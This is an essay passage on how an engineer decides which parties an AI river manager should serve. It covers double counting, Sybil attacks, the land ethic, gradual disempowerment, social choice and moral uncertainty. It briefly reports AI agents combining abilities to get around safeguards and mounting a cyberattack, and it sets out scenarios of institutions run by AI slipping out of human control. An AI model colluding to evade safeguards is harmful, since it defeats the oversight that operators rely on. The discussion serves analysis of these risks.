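Korecki acknowledges how little anyone knows about many of these processes. For now, he would rather have AI help people understand the biosphere than try to optimise it, since helping one species survive can harm another.

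## What goes wrong when the wrong entity is given a value function?

An engineer can draw up a bad list of parties for several reasons. She may describe a party incorrectly, for example by giving values to something that has none. She may also be wrong about who matters morally, which is usually the mistake behind sacrificing members for the good of a group. Even if she avoids both mistakes, people can be counted twice, profit from redrawing their groups, or get stuck with an institution's old goals. She can leave a party out for any of these reasons.

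### Values that the modeller supplies

Suppose the engineer lists the wetland as a party and has to give it a value function. Measuring the wetland won't tell her what to write, since behaviour doesn't determine values even for people. She hires a consultant, an angler, who scores the wetland by its stock of trout. The specification now records that the wetland prefers cold, deep water. A farmer could argue with an angler about whether trout matter more than onions, but it is much harder to dispute a preference attributed to the wetland itself, so the consultant's taste carries more authority than it would as one resident's opinion among twenty-two.

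This kind of error, called projection, is hard to notice because the river manager uses the trout score to choose water levels, not to forecast what the wetland will do. A failed forecast therefore can't expose the error.

Something similar happened to grazing land in the twentieth century. American range managers, following Clements, graded land by how close its plants were to the mature community that the climate supposedly allowed. Development advisers took the idea to dry parts of Africa, where they blamed herders for keeping too many animals for the land to recover. In 1988 James Ellis and David Swift argued from their research that drought controlled the plants and herds of Turkana, in northern Kenya, far more than grazing did. If they were right, the land had no balance to return to, and officials had pressed herders to sell animals to serve a goal that came from a theory. Ecologists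 still disagree about how widely this applies, but the case is evidence that projection happens and harms people.

*Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021) gives a related warning about AI. People commonly picture an AI system as a fixed policy that turns observations into actions, so designers may assume that whatever they build must always make decisions the same way. The engineer makes a similar assumption about the wetland if she gives it one permanent value function, although its species and shape keep changing. The agent model works well in many fields, but without another description of the wetland to compare it with, she can't tell which features belong to the wetland and which come from the model.

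A defender of the wetland's value function can reply that anyone protecting something that can't speak has to interpret it, as parents do with a baby, and that a rough guess about the wetland may be better than leaving it off the list. But a baby shows her parents when they guess wrong and can later tell them, while the wetland can't correct the consultant. The guardians of the Whanganui River also have to interpret, but they do it under their own names, so people know whose judgment to question.

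### Counting the farmers twice

The ten farmers want the water diverted, and the twelve townspeople want it left in the river. The table shows how the tally changes as the engineer adds parties with one vote each. It assumes that the town votes with its residents and that whoever speaks for the ecosystem also wants the water left in the river.

| Parties with a vote | Divert | Leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
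| 22 residents | 10 | 12 | Leave |
| Residents and three farm organisations | 13 | 12 | Divert |
| The same, and the town | 13 | 13 | Tie |
| The same, and the river ecosystem | 13 | 14 | Leave |

No one's preferences change from row to row. The cooperative, the irrigation company and the growers' association may all be genuine agents that want the water, so the engineer may have described everything correctly. But she has counted the farmers' wishes once when the farmers expressed them and again when their organisations did.

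Adding up utilities instead of votes doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each organisation's utility is the average of its ten members' utilities, and the engineer adds all three to Harsanyi's sum with a weight of 1. The total becomes

W = (sum over townspeople) + (1 + 3 × 1/10) × (sum over farmers)

Each farmer now counts 1.3 times as much as each townsperson, so the ten farmers together have the weight of thirteen townspeople. If each organisation's utility is the sum of its members' utilities, every farmer counts four times. The engineer has only changed the weights of ten people who were already included, though she may think she has added three more parties.

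Double counting changes the decision only when the sides are close. With seven farmers and fifteen townspeople, even counting the three organisations, the farmers would still lose by fifteen to ten. How often double counting would matter in practice is an open question that depends on what people disagree about and how they organise.

The best defence of counting organisations is that political systems often deliberately count groups as well as people. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55% of member countries, which must together contain 65% of the population. This protects small countries from a few large ones. The farmers may have a fair claim to similar protection, since the town could otherwise outvote them every year. But the engineer can protect them without assuming that the cooperative wants anything, by requiring that at least half of the farmers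 agree to any cut in their water.

### Founding new parties

Once organisations have votes, the townspeople have a reason to found an angling club, and the farmers have a reason to respond with a seed-buying circle. Ten farmers can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, while twelve townspeople can form 4,083. If both sides founded every possible group, the town would win by 4,095 votes to 1,023, counting the residents' own votes. A majority of six to five among the residents would become about four to one.

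People can also gain influence by redrawing existing groups instead of founding new ones. Suppose the manager gives one vote to each of three neighbourhoods. If two of them contain five farmers and two townspeople each, and the third contains the other eight townspeople, the neighbourhoods vote two to one for diverting the water, even though townspeople outnumber farmers twelve to ten. Politicians have drawn electoral districts this way for centuries, which is strong evidence that people exploit group boundaries.

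Software makes it much cheaper to create more entities whose wishes count. A farmer needs neighbours and some paperwork to found an association, but he can start a thousand software agents for little more than the cost of running them. Each could have its own name and stated wishes. Tests of goal-directedness wouldn't exclude them, because an agent built only to get the gates opened would probably score higher than any farmer. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, and that one college student had used a program to submit more than 7 million of them. Language models can now also write a different letter for each invented citizen.

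Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. John Douceur, who described it in 2002, argued that a network can't generally prevent such attacks unless a trusted authority checks who the participants are. Without such checks, voting becomes much less useful. Suppose the manager wants a rule under which nobody gains by voting several times and nobody does worse by voting than by staying at home. Extra votes for diverting can't raise its chances, or a farmer would cast them, and they can't lower its chances, or some farmers would do better to stay at home. So after one farmer has voted, further votes for diverting make no difference, and the same holds for the town's votes. A vote of twelve to ten must then have the same result as a vote of one to one, and a rule that treats both plans alike has to toss a coin. Vincent Conitzer proved in 2008 that a rule of this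 kind can do no better than follow unanimous votes and otherwise leave the decision to chance.

People mostly form associations because they need them. The growers' association, for example, existed long before anyone thought of a river manager. But sham groups were rare because setting them up took effort and money. A court can look behind a sham company, but courts can't examine a thousand new agents every afternoon.

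### The good of the whole

In 1949 the American conservationist Aldo Leopold proposed a "land ethic", under which an act is right if it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", meaning soils, waters, plants and animals taken together. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott became its best-known defender. In *Animal Liberation* (1980), he argued that the good of this community is the highest good, which sets the land ethic apart from the animal liberation movement's concern for the pain of individual animals. Callicott saw no inconsistency between Leopold's land ethic and his lifelong hunting.

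When deer multiply until they threaten a forest, conservationists shoot some of them. Callicott's later essay *The land ethic* explains that killing a fellow member of the biotic community isn't wrong in itself, because the community depends on death: energy moves through it when its members eat each other. But people are also members, and more than six billion of them threatened the community far more than any herd of deer. Another philosopher, William Aiken, concluded that the land ethic would make it our duty to eliminate 90% of humanity. Callicott had invited such readings in 1980 by suggesting that environmentalists' misanthropy was a measure of how far they centred their ethics on the living world. *J. Baird Callicott on Misanthropy* (2008) reprints the passage.

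Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called this "environmental fascism" in 1983. *Inherit the Wasteland* presents the objection as one of consistency. If the good of the whole justifies culling plants and animals that threaten it, it must also justify culling people who threaten it.

Callicott found Regan's charge "importunate". His main answer, according to the course notes *J. Baird Callicott*, is that the land ethic adds to our older duties without replacing them. Belonging to the biotic community doesn't cancel the duty to respect human rights, just as becoming a citizen doesn't cancel duties to family. He also revised his theory. Peped's *Extract 1*, a text on environmental ethics, reports that he now gives intrinsic value to the members of a community as well as to the community itself. Callicott later explained that people in the 1970s were confusing environmental ethics with animal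 liberation, so he had tried to make the contrast between the two as sharp as he could.

If both the whole and its members count, someone has to decide between them when they conflict. Callicott proposed two principles for doing this, which *On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* (2005) examines. Duties from older and more intimate communities take precedence over duties from newer and more impersonal ones, and stronger interests take precedence over weaker ones. Suppose the farmers could plant a second crop each year by taking water that the wetland needs to survive. The first principle favours the farmers, because human communities are closer to us than the biotic one. The second seems to favour the wetland, because its survival is at stake and the farmers would lose only some extra income.

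According to the 2005 paper, Callicott never clearly explained how to identify and compare communities. A community can also be old without being intimate. A farmer's valley may have had a wetland for ten thousand years, while her closest friends live in a town founded in 1950. The second principle also requires us to measure the strength of a wetland's interests, but the case that wetlands have any is weak.

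Callicott had also criticised another philosopher, Christopher Stone, for moral pluralism, which means relying on more than one moral theory. Varner (1991), in *No Holism without Pluralism*, replies that Leopold's own view requires pluralism too, because if ecosystems matter directly at all, it must be for a very different reason from the one usually given for individual people. Animal Ethics objects that almost all defenders of ecosystems make an exception for humans. They accept shooting deer to save a threatened plant but don't propose shooting people, who do much more damage, and they offer no principle that justifies the difference.

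This dispute is almost entirely about what the theory implies. According to *Ecofascism*, a reference-work entry, no authoritarian regime devoted mainly to protecting nature has yet existed, although people later came to see some elements of Nazism as ecofascist. But people do cull deer and other animals, following the reasoning that Regan attacked. An AI system could also apply a maxim more literally than a philosopher would. When Leopold's maxim seemed to lead to a conclusion Callicott rejected, he added principles to block it. An AI system managing a river and told to maximise the integrity of the valley's biotic community would have those principles only if somebody wrote them in.

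Societies raise the same problem, even if nobody believes that a society matters apart from its people. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, apply to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one person. Someone can sensibly have a tooth drilled today to avoid worse pain next month, because the person who has the drilling is also the one who benefits. If one person suffers and another benefits, nothing compensates the first. Robert Nozick similarly argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that accepts a sacrifice for its own good, only different individuals, and that to use one of them for the others' benefit is simply to use her. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

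Suppose flooding one farm would lower its owner's utility by 15 points and raise that of each of the other 21 residents by one. The sum rises by 6, so a manager that maximises it floods the farm. Even if the engineer measured every utility correctly and gave everyone equal moral standing, on Rawls's view she still made a mistake, because she treated the valley's total as if a single person enjoyed it.

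Utilitarians answer that the sum includes the farmer's full loss, and that the 21 people who would go without are separate persons too. Derek Parfit added in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if the unity of a single life is less deep than we usually think, the boundary between lives may also matter less. Nearly everyone accepts some sacrifices for others, such as a town taxing its residents to build a flood wall, and the appeal to separateness doesn't show how large a sacrifice is too large. But it does give the engineer a reason to consider limits on what the manager may do to any one resident, whatever the total.

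### Goals that outlive their purpose

Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St. Louis who died in 1851, left money to help poor travellers passing through the city on their way to settle in the West. The settlers eventually stopped coming, and the money kept growing until a court allowed the city to help other travellers. An institution's goals can remain in force long after they stop being useful, even when everyone involved means well.

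An AI system could make this worse because it can carry out the goals as well as preserve them. Suppose the irrigation company tells the river manager to sell as much water as possible, and ten years later most farmers want to switch to crops that need little water. If people run the company, staff hear the farmers' complaints, and some bend the rules or resign. If AI systems operate the pumps, send out the bills and apply to renew the licence, the company can carry on without anyone who might object.

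Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend this worry to civilisation as a whole, in a process they call "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without them. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers, and cultures needed people to make and pass on songs. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose much of their reason to keep people well off. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or betraying anyone. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist in others, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing law and public opinion. Anyone who refuses to replace people with AI risks losing to competitors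 who are willing to do it.

Some historical evidence supports the part of the argument about states. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic, and one proposed explanation is that their governments don't need to tax their citizens. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that oil didn't seem to make them more authoritarian. The rest of the argument is a forecast about conditions that have never existed.

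*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everybody would. If AI systems do all the work, the income goes to their owners, who are people. AI may also produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to watch and read. If the AI systems are aligned, the heads of a few governments and companies can ask them whether current policy will leave everyone powerless. Because these leaders are few and deal with each other repeatedly, they should be able to cooperate. The notes conclude that the more convincing disempowerment scenarios require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. They estimate that everyone being disempowered despite technical alignment being solved is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe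 from misaligned AI. They add that a slow process leaves more time to respond.

In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's defenders says that even giving each person a perfectly loyal AI representative might not solve problems that require everyone to act together. He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace, or they might race to make threats they can't take back. He is uncertain, and sees the main open question as whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once.

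Competition can produce the same result without fighting. Suppose one irrigation company tells its AI system to win as many customers as possible, and its rival gives the same order but requires people to approve every decision. If approval takes days and customers want answers in seconds, the first company will take customers from the rival. The rival's managers can understand this and still have no good option unless the law imposes the same rule on both companies.

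Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds the process up, and leave out conflict and organised resistance. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A bank can fail merely because its customers believe it will, and people who expect to lose their influence may organise long before they have lost it. Jedlička doesn't find this reassuring, since he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict. He somewhat overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that each way of resisting depends on institutions under the same pressure, but they give no strong reason to think that resistance would always fail.

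The engineer's specification has a problem whichever side of this dispute is right. If the critics are right and a few owners keep control, a manager that serves the irrigation company's goals will serve those owners, and the farmers will still have lost their say. This problem can arise even if she described the company accurately and didn't overrate its moral standing, because it may have been a real agent with a legitimate mandate when she wrote down its goals.

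Entrenchment can also be useful. People create institutions partly to bind themselves, and a water agreement would be worth little if any angry majority could cancel it in a dry summer. Such a commitment is useful as long as the people it binds can still change it through some slower procedure, such as the court in the case of Mullanphy's fund.

### Parties left off the list

To avoid these errors, an engineer might list only the twenty-two residents. This prevents double counting and removes the reward for founding clubs, but it can leave out things that matter, such as the valley's dialect and other shared goods. She can cover most shared goods by asking residents what they want for the valley as well as for themselves.

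People who don't live in the valley yet are harder to include. Suppose the groundwater under the fields took thousands of years to collect and the valley could use it up in forty. All twenty-two residents might vote to pump it, and those who will live there in a century have no vote. The engineer could add them to the list, but this may not help because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Forty years of pumping would change who moves to the valley, who meets whom, and which children they have. Most of the people living there after the water has gone would never have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, pumping hasn't made them worse off, so even a complete list of present and future individuals may contain nobody with a complaint.

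Someone who still thinks it wrong to use up the water has to care about whoever will live in the valley, without comparing how particular people would fare. One of the better arguments for listing groups as agents is that a lasting group, such as the town, could speak for these future residents. But lasting groups don't always look ahead. The growers' association drew its full water allowance for thirty years while salt built up in the soil that its future members would inherit.

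The engineer can also make a descriptive mistake by leaving groups out of her forecasts. In the discursive dilemma, for example, the association buys water even though most of its board members would not. A manager that polled the members would expect no purchase and might not have enough water stored when the order came.

Such mistakes can be dangerous with AI agents. Jørgensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that individually rational AI agents can quickly exhaust a shared resource, and that several agents with harmless abilities might combine them to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Testing the agents one at a time might reveal nothing wrong. This concern is no longer only theoretical, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working separately.

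An individualist can reply that groups act only through their members, so a good enough model of the members would predict everything a group does. That is true if the model also includes the by-laws, the messages members exchange and the order in which they vote. A list of twenty-two people and their preferences contains none of this. The engineer can account for it by modelling the association as an agent when she forecasts its water orders, without giving it a vote on where the water goes.

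## How can the question be settled before values are specified?

The engineer needs a list of parties before the river manager starts work. She can include whatever behaves like an agent, or whatever meets a moral criterion such as being able to suffer. She can also set up a fair procedure for choosing the parties and accept the result, or keep several lists and give each some influence.

### Listing whatever goals predict

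If the list contains every entity whose behaviour can be predicted well by attributing goals to it, the engineer needs a frame, a record of behaviour and, ideally, some experiments. The formal tests can then settle much of the question. Korinek and Balwit's usefulness test suggests a list of this kind, but they call their definition shallow and note that ethicists use "agent" to mean someone who is morally accountable for what she does.

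Usefulness also depends on the observer. Suppose the river manager forecasts water orders by treating the growers' association as one agent, because simulating ten farmers and their meetings takes too long. After a hardware upgrade, it can simulate them all and no longer needs the shortcut. If the list contains whatever the manager finds useful to model as an agent, the association drops off it, although nothing in the valley has changed. Dennett could answer that the pattern in the association's votes is still there whether or not the manager uses it. Dropping the association hardly matters for forecasting, but nobody's claim to water should depend on how fast the manager's computer is.

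Abel and colleagues don't claim to have a perfect rule for choosing frames. Even a perfect rule would settle only which parties to model in forecasts, and the engineer would still need another way to decide whom the manager should serve.

### Starting from a moral criterion

Someone who thinks suffering is what matters will start with the beings that can suffer. This approach requires evidence about minds as well as a moral argument, and for many animals the evidence is unclear. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that people should take precautions in proportion to the risk whenever there is a realistic possibility that an animal can feel, without waiting for certainty.

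A well-known dispute about where to start concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a system should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to moral opinions. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by this if he were the person he hopes to be, the system shouldn't treat the killing as something Fred wants. The system would act where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree, and leave options open where they don't.

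Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive today. He thinks the programmers have no right to a larger say than anyone else, and he wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the system. Other species could join later if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured including them, for instance by extending citizenship to chimpanzees. He meant the scheme as a starting point, with humanity deciding what should replace it.

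Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects to starting with humans alone. He imagines a system that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the laboratory that built it. Even men who knew more and thought longer might not give women's interests full weight, and few people would take that risk if they could include women from the start. Moret thinks the same reasoning covers animals and any future digital minds that can feel. The risk to animals is greater, since people usually care less about other species, and factory farms show how much suffering they will cause for cheap meat. A superintelligence that neglected nonhuman minds might spread wild animals to other planets or run vast simulations full of suffering, so Moret considers even a small chance of neglect very serious.

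He discusses a reply from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who suggests that people's preferences already include the welfare of animals, and that it may be hard to justify building a system that cares more about animals than people do. The analogy is a good answer to the first point, because a man could say just as truthfully that men already care about women.

However, the analogy supports counting animals' interests better than it supports extrapolating their wishes. A woman the system left out could say what she would want if she knew more, but it is much less clear what a minnow would want if it knew more and thought faster, or whether it would still be a minnow. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about babies. A six-month-old's mind, extrapolated by itself, might never become anything like an adult's, because the expectation that babies will grow up comes from their genes and their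 parents.

In an online discussion of his paper, Moret granted that ants or dust mites might take over if the system combined every creature's current wishes. He thought this much less clear if the system extrapolated those wishes, because the ants' might then include raising real ants to a superhuman level. This makes the ants' influence less alarming only because very different beings would replace them.

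Moret says that other reasons could outweigh his, and that it isn't completely clear which proposal would be best to attempt in practice. It would be easier for the river manager's engineer to protect the fish from suffering without extrapolating anything. But a criterion of sentience doesn't determine how much a fish counts compared with a farmer, or who may give the manager instructions.

### Leaving it to a fair procedure

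In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that an engineer who distrusts her own moral judgment can't avoid ethical choices by asking the people of the valley to decide. Before any procedure can combine people's views, someone has to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Having standing in Baum's sense isn't the same as mattering for one's own sake.

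Designers can decide who has standing without noticing. A self-driving car that drives faster saves its occupants time but causes more pollution for everyone else. Baum cites a study that found a car's programming can change its energy efficiency by 13%. If designers have the car learn how to drive from its occupants' habits, they give everyone else no say.

Measuring people's values is just as difficult, because one person can hold conflicting views. An environmentalist may drive fast but believe people should drive slowly. A self-driving car would speed if it learned from her driving, but not if it followed what she said when asked. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the present against the future. The annual discount rates in these studies ranged from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing.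 Much of this spread seems to come from differences in how researchers measured the rates.

A range like this could decide what happens to the valley's groundwater. Suppose pumping it out is worth 30 points to today's residents and will cost the people living there in forty years 50 points. If only today's residents have a say, the later loss counts for as much as they care about it, which at a discount rate r is

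50 / (1 + r)⁴⁰

At a rate of 1%, the loss counts for about 34 points, so the manager leaves the water in the ground. At 3%, it counts for about 15, and the manager pumps. An engineer's choice between two surveys could therefore determine whether the manager pumps, even if she thought she was only collecting opinions.

The rule for combining views can matter as much as the choice of whose views to include. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it and soon began producing obscenities. People who wrote more had more influence, so a vocal minority did most of the training. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this, but it fails if AI systems also get votes, since their owners can copy them. People could also change the population that a system learns from, and Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*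 mentions fertility policy and even genocide as possible means.

Vincent Conitzer, who proved the earlier result about voting under false names, and several colleagues applied social choice theory to AI training in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Developers often train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. The usual method fits one scoring rule to all these judgments, so it treats a real disagreement between two groups as noise in one person's opinions. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose deliberately whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

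One standard for voting rules is independence of clones, which means adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't change whether that option or a rival wins. Suppose the residents of a valley vote on whether to divert a river, and the plan with the most first choices wins. Leaving the water beats diverting it by twelve votes to ten. If someone adds a plan to leave nearly all the water, and the twelve townspeople who wanted to leave it split seven to five between the two similar plans, diverting wins with ten votes. We can use social choice theory to identify voting rules that avoid this.

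Social choice theory is less helpful for deciding who the voters are, since most of its theorems assume a fixed list. Developers can sometimes avoid a common decision by building separate systems for groups that disagree. Farmers and townspeople could each have their own chatbot, but they would have to share the system that operates the gates.

Baum concludes that whom designers include often matters more than whether they consult society or build in an ethical view of their own. A system that counts future generations may protect groundwater in either case.

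### Speaking for those who cannot

Fish and future residents can't answer a survey. Baum suggests that where no other measurement works, a proxy has to describe what the absent party would want, much as a trusted friend votes on behalf of someone who can't attend. Someone must then choose the proxy and decide how much the proxy's guesses should count.

Morris and Peng (2026), in *Beyond Human Values*, look for answers in environmental governance, where people have tried to represent nature for decades. They contrast two treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, relied on scientific panels whose findings fed into binding revisions, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Atmospheric levels of the main ozone-destroying chemicals have since fallen. The Convention on Biological Diversity set broad targets and had no effective way to hold countries to them.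 The world fully met none of the convention's twenty targets for 2020.

A representative also needs independence. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River guardians with legal authority to speak for it. In India, by contrast, the Uttarakhand High Court declared the Ganga and Yamuna rivers legal persons in 2017 and made serving government officials their guardians. Those officials belonged to the administration that had failed to control the rivers' pollution. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling about four months later.

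Morris and Peng draw four requirements from six cases: credible knowledge of what an ecosystem needs, a representative with a clear mandate, measurements that powerful people can't easily ignore, and a way for all this to change decisions. The wetland's guardian in the valley therefore shouldn't work for the irrigation company, and she should be able to keep the gates shut if the oxygen in the water falls below an agreed level.

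Six cases can't show how much these arrangements alone matter. The ozone treaty also had easier conditions, since relatively few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were becoming available. There was no such simple replacement for clearing forests.

Morris and Peng would also extend AI training with Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback, which adds sources such as sensor readings, climate models and Indigenous knowledge to human ratings. A system planning a factory's output would then show the factory's managers the effects on water and wildlife along with the profits. Morris and Peng acknowledge that merging carbon levels, extinctions and water use into one score requires value judgments. A reader of their post asked whether the earth wants to stay the same or to change, and in what way. A guardian can work without an answer because people have written her mandate, but those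 people must already have decided that the wetland deserves protection.

### Keeping several answers open

After all this, the engineer may still not know whether fish count. Philosophers have developed methods for acting under moral uncertainty, and the simplest is to weight each view by her credence in it, meaning how probable she thinks it is. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). If p₁ is her credence in a view and v₁(a) is the score it gives to option a, the option's expected score is

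E(a) = p₁v₁(a) + p₂v₂(a) + … + pₙvₙ(a)

Suppose the manager has to drain a side channel so that workers can clean it. Draining it overnight benefits the residents by 2 points but strands fish, harming them by 10 points. Draining it over three days benefits the residents by only 1.5 points but gives the fish time to swim out.

| | Overnight | Over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Only residents count | 2 | 1.5 |
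| Fish count too | −8 | 1.5 |
| Expected score if fish have a 10% chance of counting | 1 | 1.5 |

The slower method is the better choice whenever the engineer thinks there is more than a 5% chance that fish count, so she can choose it even if she thinks they probably don't.

The method requires every view to use the same scale. The example assumes that ten points of harm to fish are as bad as ten points of harm to people, but someone who thinks fish count may not know how to make that comparison. A view based on rights might not use points at all.

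Another defect is that an improbable view can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. Suppose the engineer gives a one-in-a-million chance to the view that every bacterium matters, and on that view draining the channel slowly loses a billion points. The expected loss is 1,000 points, which outweighs the stakes on the other views, so she would drain it overnight. She could prevent this by rescaling the views so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each. But with only two options, she would then always follow the more credible view. Here that is the residents-only view, so she would drain the channel overnight to gain half a point on it, even though draining slowly is 9.5 points better on the other view.

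Nick Bostrom suggested another method in 2009, which is to imagine a parliament where each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain with each other, so they can give way on questions that matter less to their view. Suppose the engineer gives the fish view a credence of 30%, and the parliament must also decide whether to take extra water in July. Taking it would benefit the residents by 6 points and harm the fish by 8, a net loss of 2 points under the fish view.

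If the delegates can't agree, a random draw settles each question, with a 70% chance for the residents-only view and a 30% chance for the fish view. Compared with losing both questions, the residents-only delegates can expect to gain 0.7 × (0.5 + 6) = 4.55 points, and the fish delegates 0.3 × (9.5 + 2) = 3.45. Both do better by agreeing to drain the channel slowly and take the extra water, which gives the residents-only delegates 6 points and the fish delegates 9.5, each on their own scale. The delegates never have to compare points across the two scales. A view with a credence of one in a million has almost no power.

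However, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a formal version of such bargaining and found that the result depends on what happens if talks fail and on which questions the delegates settle together. If the channel is the only question, the fish delegates have nothing to trade. If the gates stay shut until everyone agrees, they have a much stronger bargaining position over the July water. The engineer has to make these choices too, and the delegates' moral views don't determine them.

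She also has to avoid confusing credence in a view with its popularity. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation, and observe that alignment researchers often use social aggregation to deal with moral uncertainty, without always saying so. If eight of the twenty-two residents think fish matter, it doesn't follow that fish are 36% likely to matter. The delegates in the parliament represent views about fish, not the fish or the residents.

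### Working through the valley

The engineer can use each approach for the part of the question it handles best. The following sequence combines these approaches and is not an established method. She begins with a long list of candidates, including some she expects to reject, so that others can see and challenge the rejections. She then asks about description, moral standing and authority separately.

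| Candidate | Do goals predict what it does? | Does it matter for its own sake? | May it instruct the manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each resident | Mostly | Yes | Yes, through a vote |
| Growers' association and cooperative | Often, depending on their rules | Probably not | No |
| Irrigation company | Partly | Probably not | Yes, within its licence |
| Town | Partly | Probably not | Only if the law says so |
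| Fish and herons | Yes, for food and danger | Yes, if they can suffer | No |
| Wetland | Rarely | Disputed, with weak arguments in favour | Only through a legal guardian |
| Future residents | Nobody can test this yet | Yes, whoever they turn out to be | No |
| River manager | Yes | Probably not | No |

The answers in the table are judgments, and readers who reject them can point to the particular cell they dispute. For example, a farmer who thinks the association deserves more influence has to say whether it matters for its own sake or should have authority, and these claims need different evidence.

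Next, the engineer removes claims she has already counted through a group's members. She can ask what would be left of a claim if every member dropped it. If all ten farmers stopped wanting the water, little would support the association's claim except contracts that other people rely on. The manager should honour those contracts, but the association gets no vote of its own. The town loses its vote for the same reason. Much of the wetland's claim consists of the residents' affection for it and the interests of its animals, which are already counted, so only the disputed claim that the wetland matters in itself remains.

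She still doesn't know whether to count the animals and the future residents, so she specifies values under each answer and compares what the manager would do. The table gives invented effects in points, compared with not taking the action or, for the side channel, with draining it over three days.

| Action | Residents | Animals | Future residents | Who has to count for the answer to be no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
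| Open the gates in a wet April | +20 | 0 | 0 | The answer is yes on every list |
| Divert the river all summer | −6 | −20 | 0 | The answer is no on every list |
| Drain the channel overnight | +0.5 | −10 | 0 | Animals |
| Pump out the groundwater | +30 | 0 | −50 | Future residents |

The engineer can settle the dispute about diverting the river without deciding whether ecosystems have interests, although the answer seemed to depend on which parties were counted. Once the organisations lose their extra votes, the residents reject the plan by twelve to ten, and the plan also loses on the points in the table. Counting the animals doesn't change the result, and neither would adding a guardian for the wetland who wanted the water left in the river.

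That result would change if the farmers needed the water to keep their farms. Diverting it might then benefit the residents as a whole by 6 points. The choice would depend on the animals' 20 points, so the engineer could no longer set the question aside.

Only two disagreements currently affect what the manager does. The one about the channel is easier to settle, because the residents lose only half a point if it is drained slowly, and even people who doubt that fish matter may accept that. The one about the groundwater is harder, because one side has to lose a lot. But the comparison narrows it to whether the future residents' loss counts at least 60% as much as an equal loss today. If it does, the manager leaves the water in the ground, so someone who would count it at 70% and someone who would count it in full support the same decision.

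The sequence is only as good as the engineer's test cases. The manager will face decisions she didn't think of, and a difference between lists that seemed harmless in April may matter in a drought. She would have to repeat the comparison when the manager takes on new tasks or when someone reports an effect she missed. The points are also guesses, so she should vary them to see which results stay the same.

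### Who chooses the choosers?

The most serious objection is that nobody can settle the list before specifying values, because deciding who counts is already a value judgment. If the residents vote on whether to count the fish, someone has already decided that the residents get a vote. Baum describes this as the question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

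Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A natural solution is to include everyone the decision affects, but who is affected depends on the outcome, which depends on who takes part. For example, a village downstream runs dry only if the valley's residents decide to divert the river. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that this principle would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean almost everyone in the world.

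The objection is right that there is no neutral place to start. Yudkowsky accepts this about his own proposal, since the programmers would still be the ones deciding to hand decisions to humanity. But some starting points are easier to correct than others, which is his main reason for beginning with humanity's combined wishes instead of granting each person's wishes separately. Humanity could later decide to grant wishes separately, but individuals who started out that way would have no way to change the rules between them.

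The engineer can likewise treat her list as provisional, but it might still never be corrected. If it contained only the ten farmers, they would have a reason never to admit the twelve townspeople. If it contained all twenty-two residents and a majority could change it, the townspeople could remove the farmers. Yudkowsky concedes that under his scheme, 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The only protection he considers acceptable is to let the programmers, or a judge they appoint, switch the system off before it takes effect.

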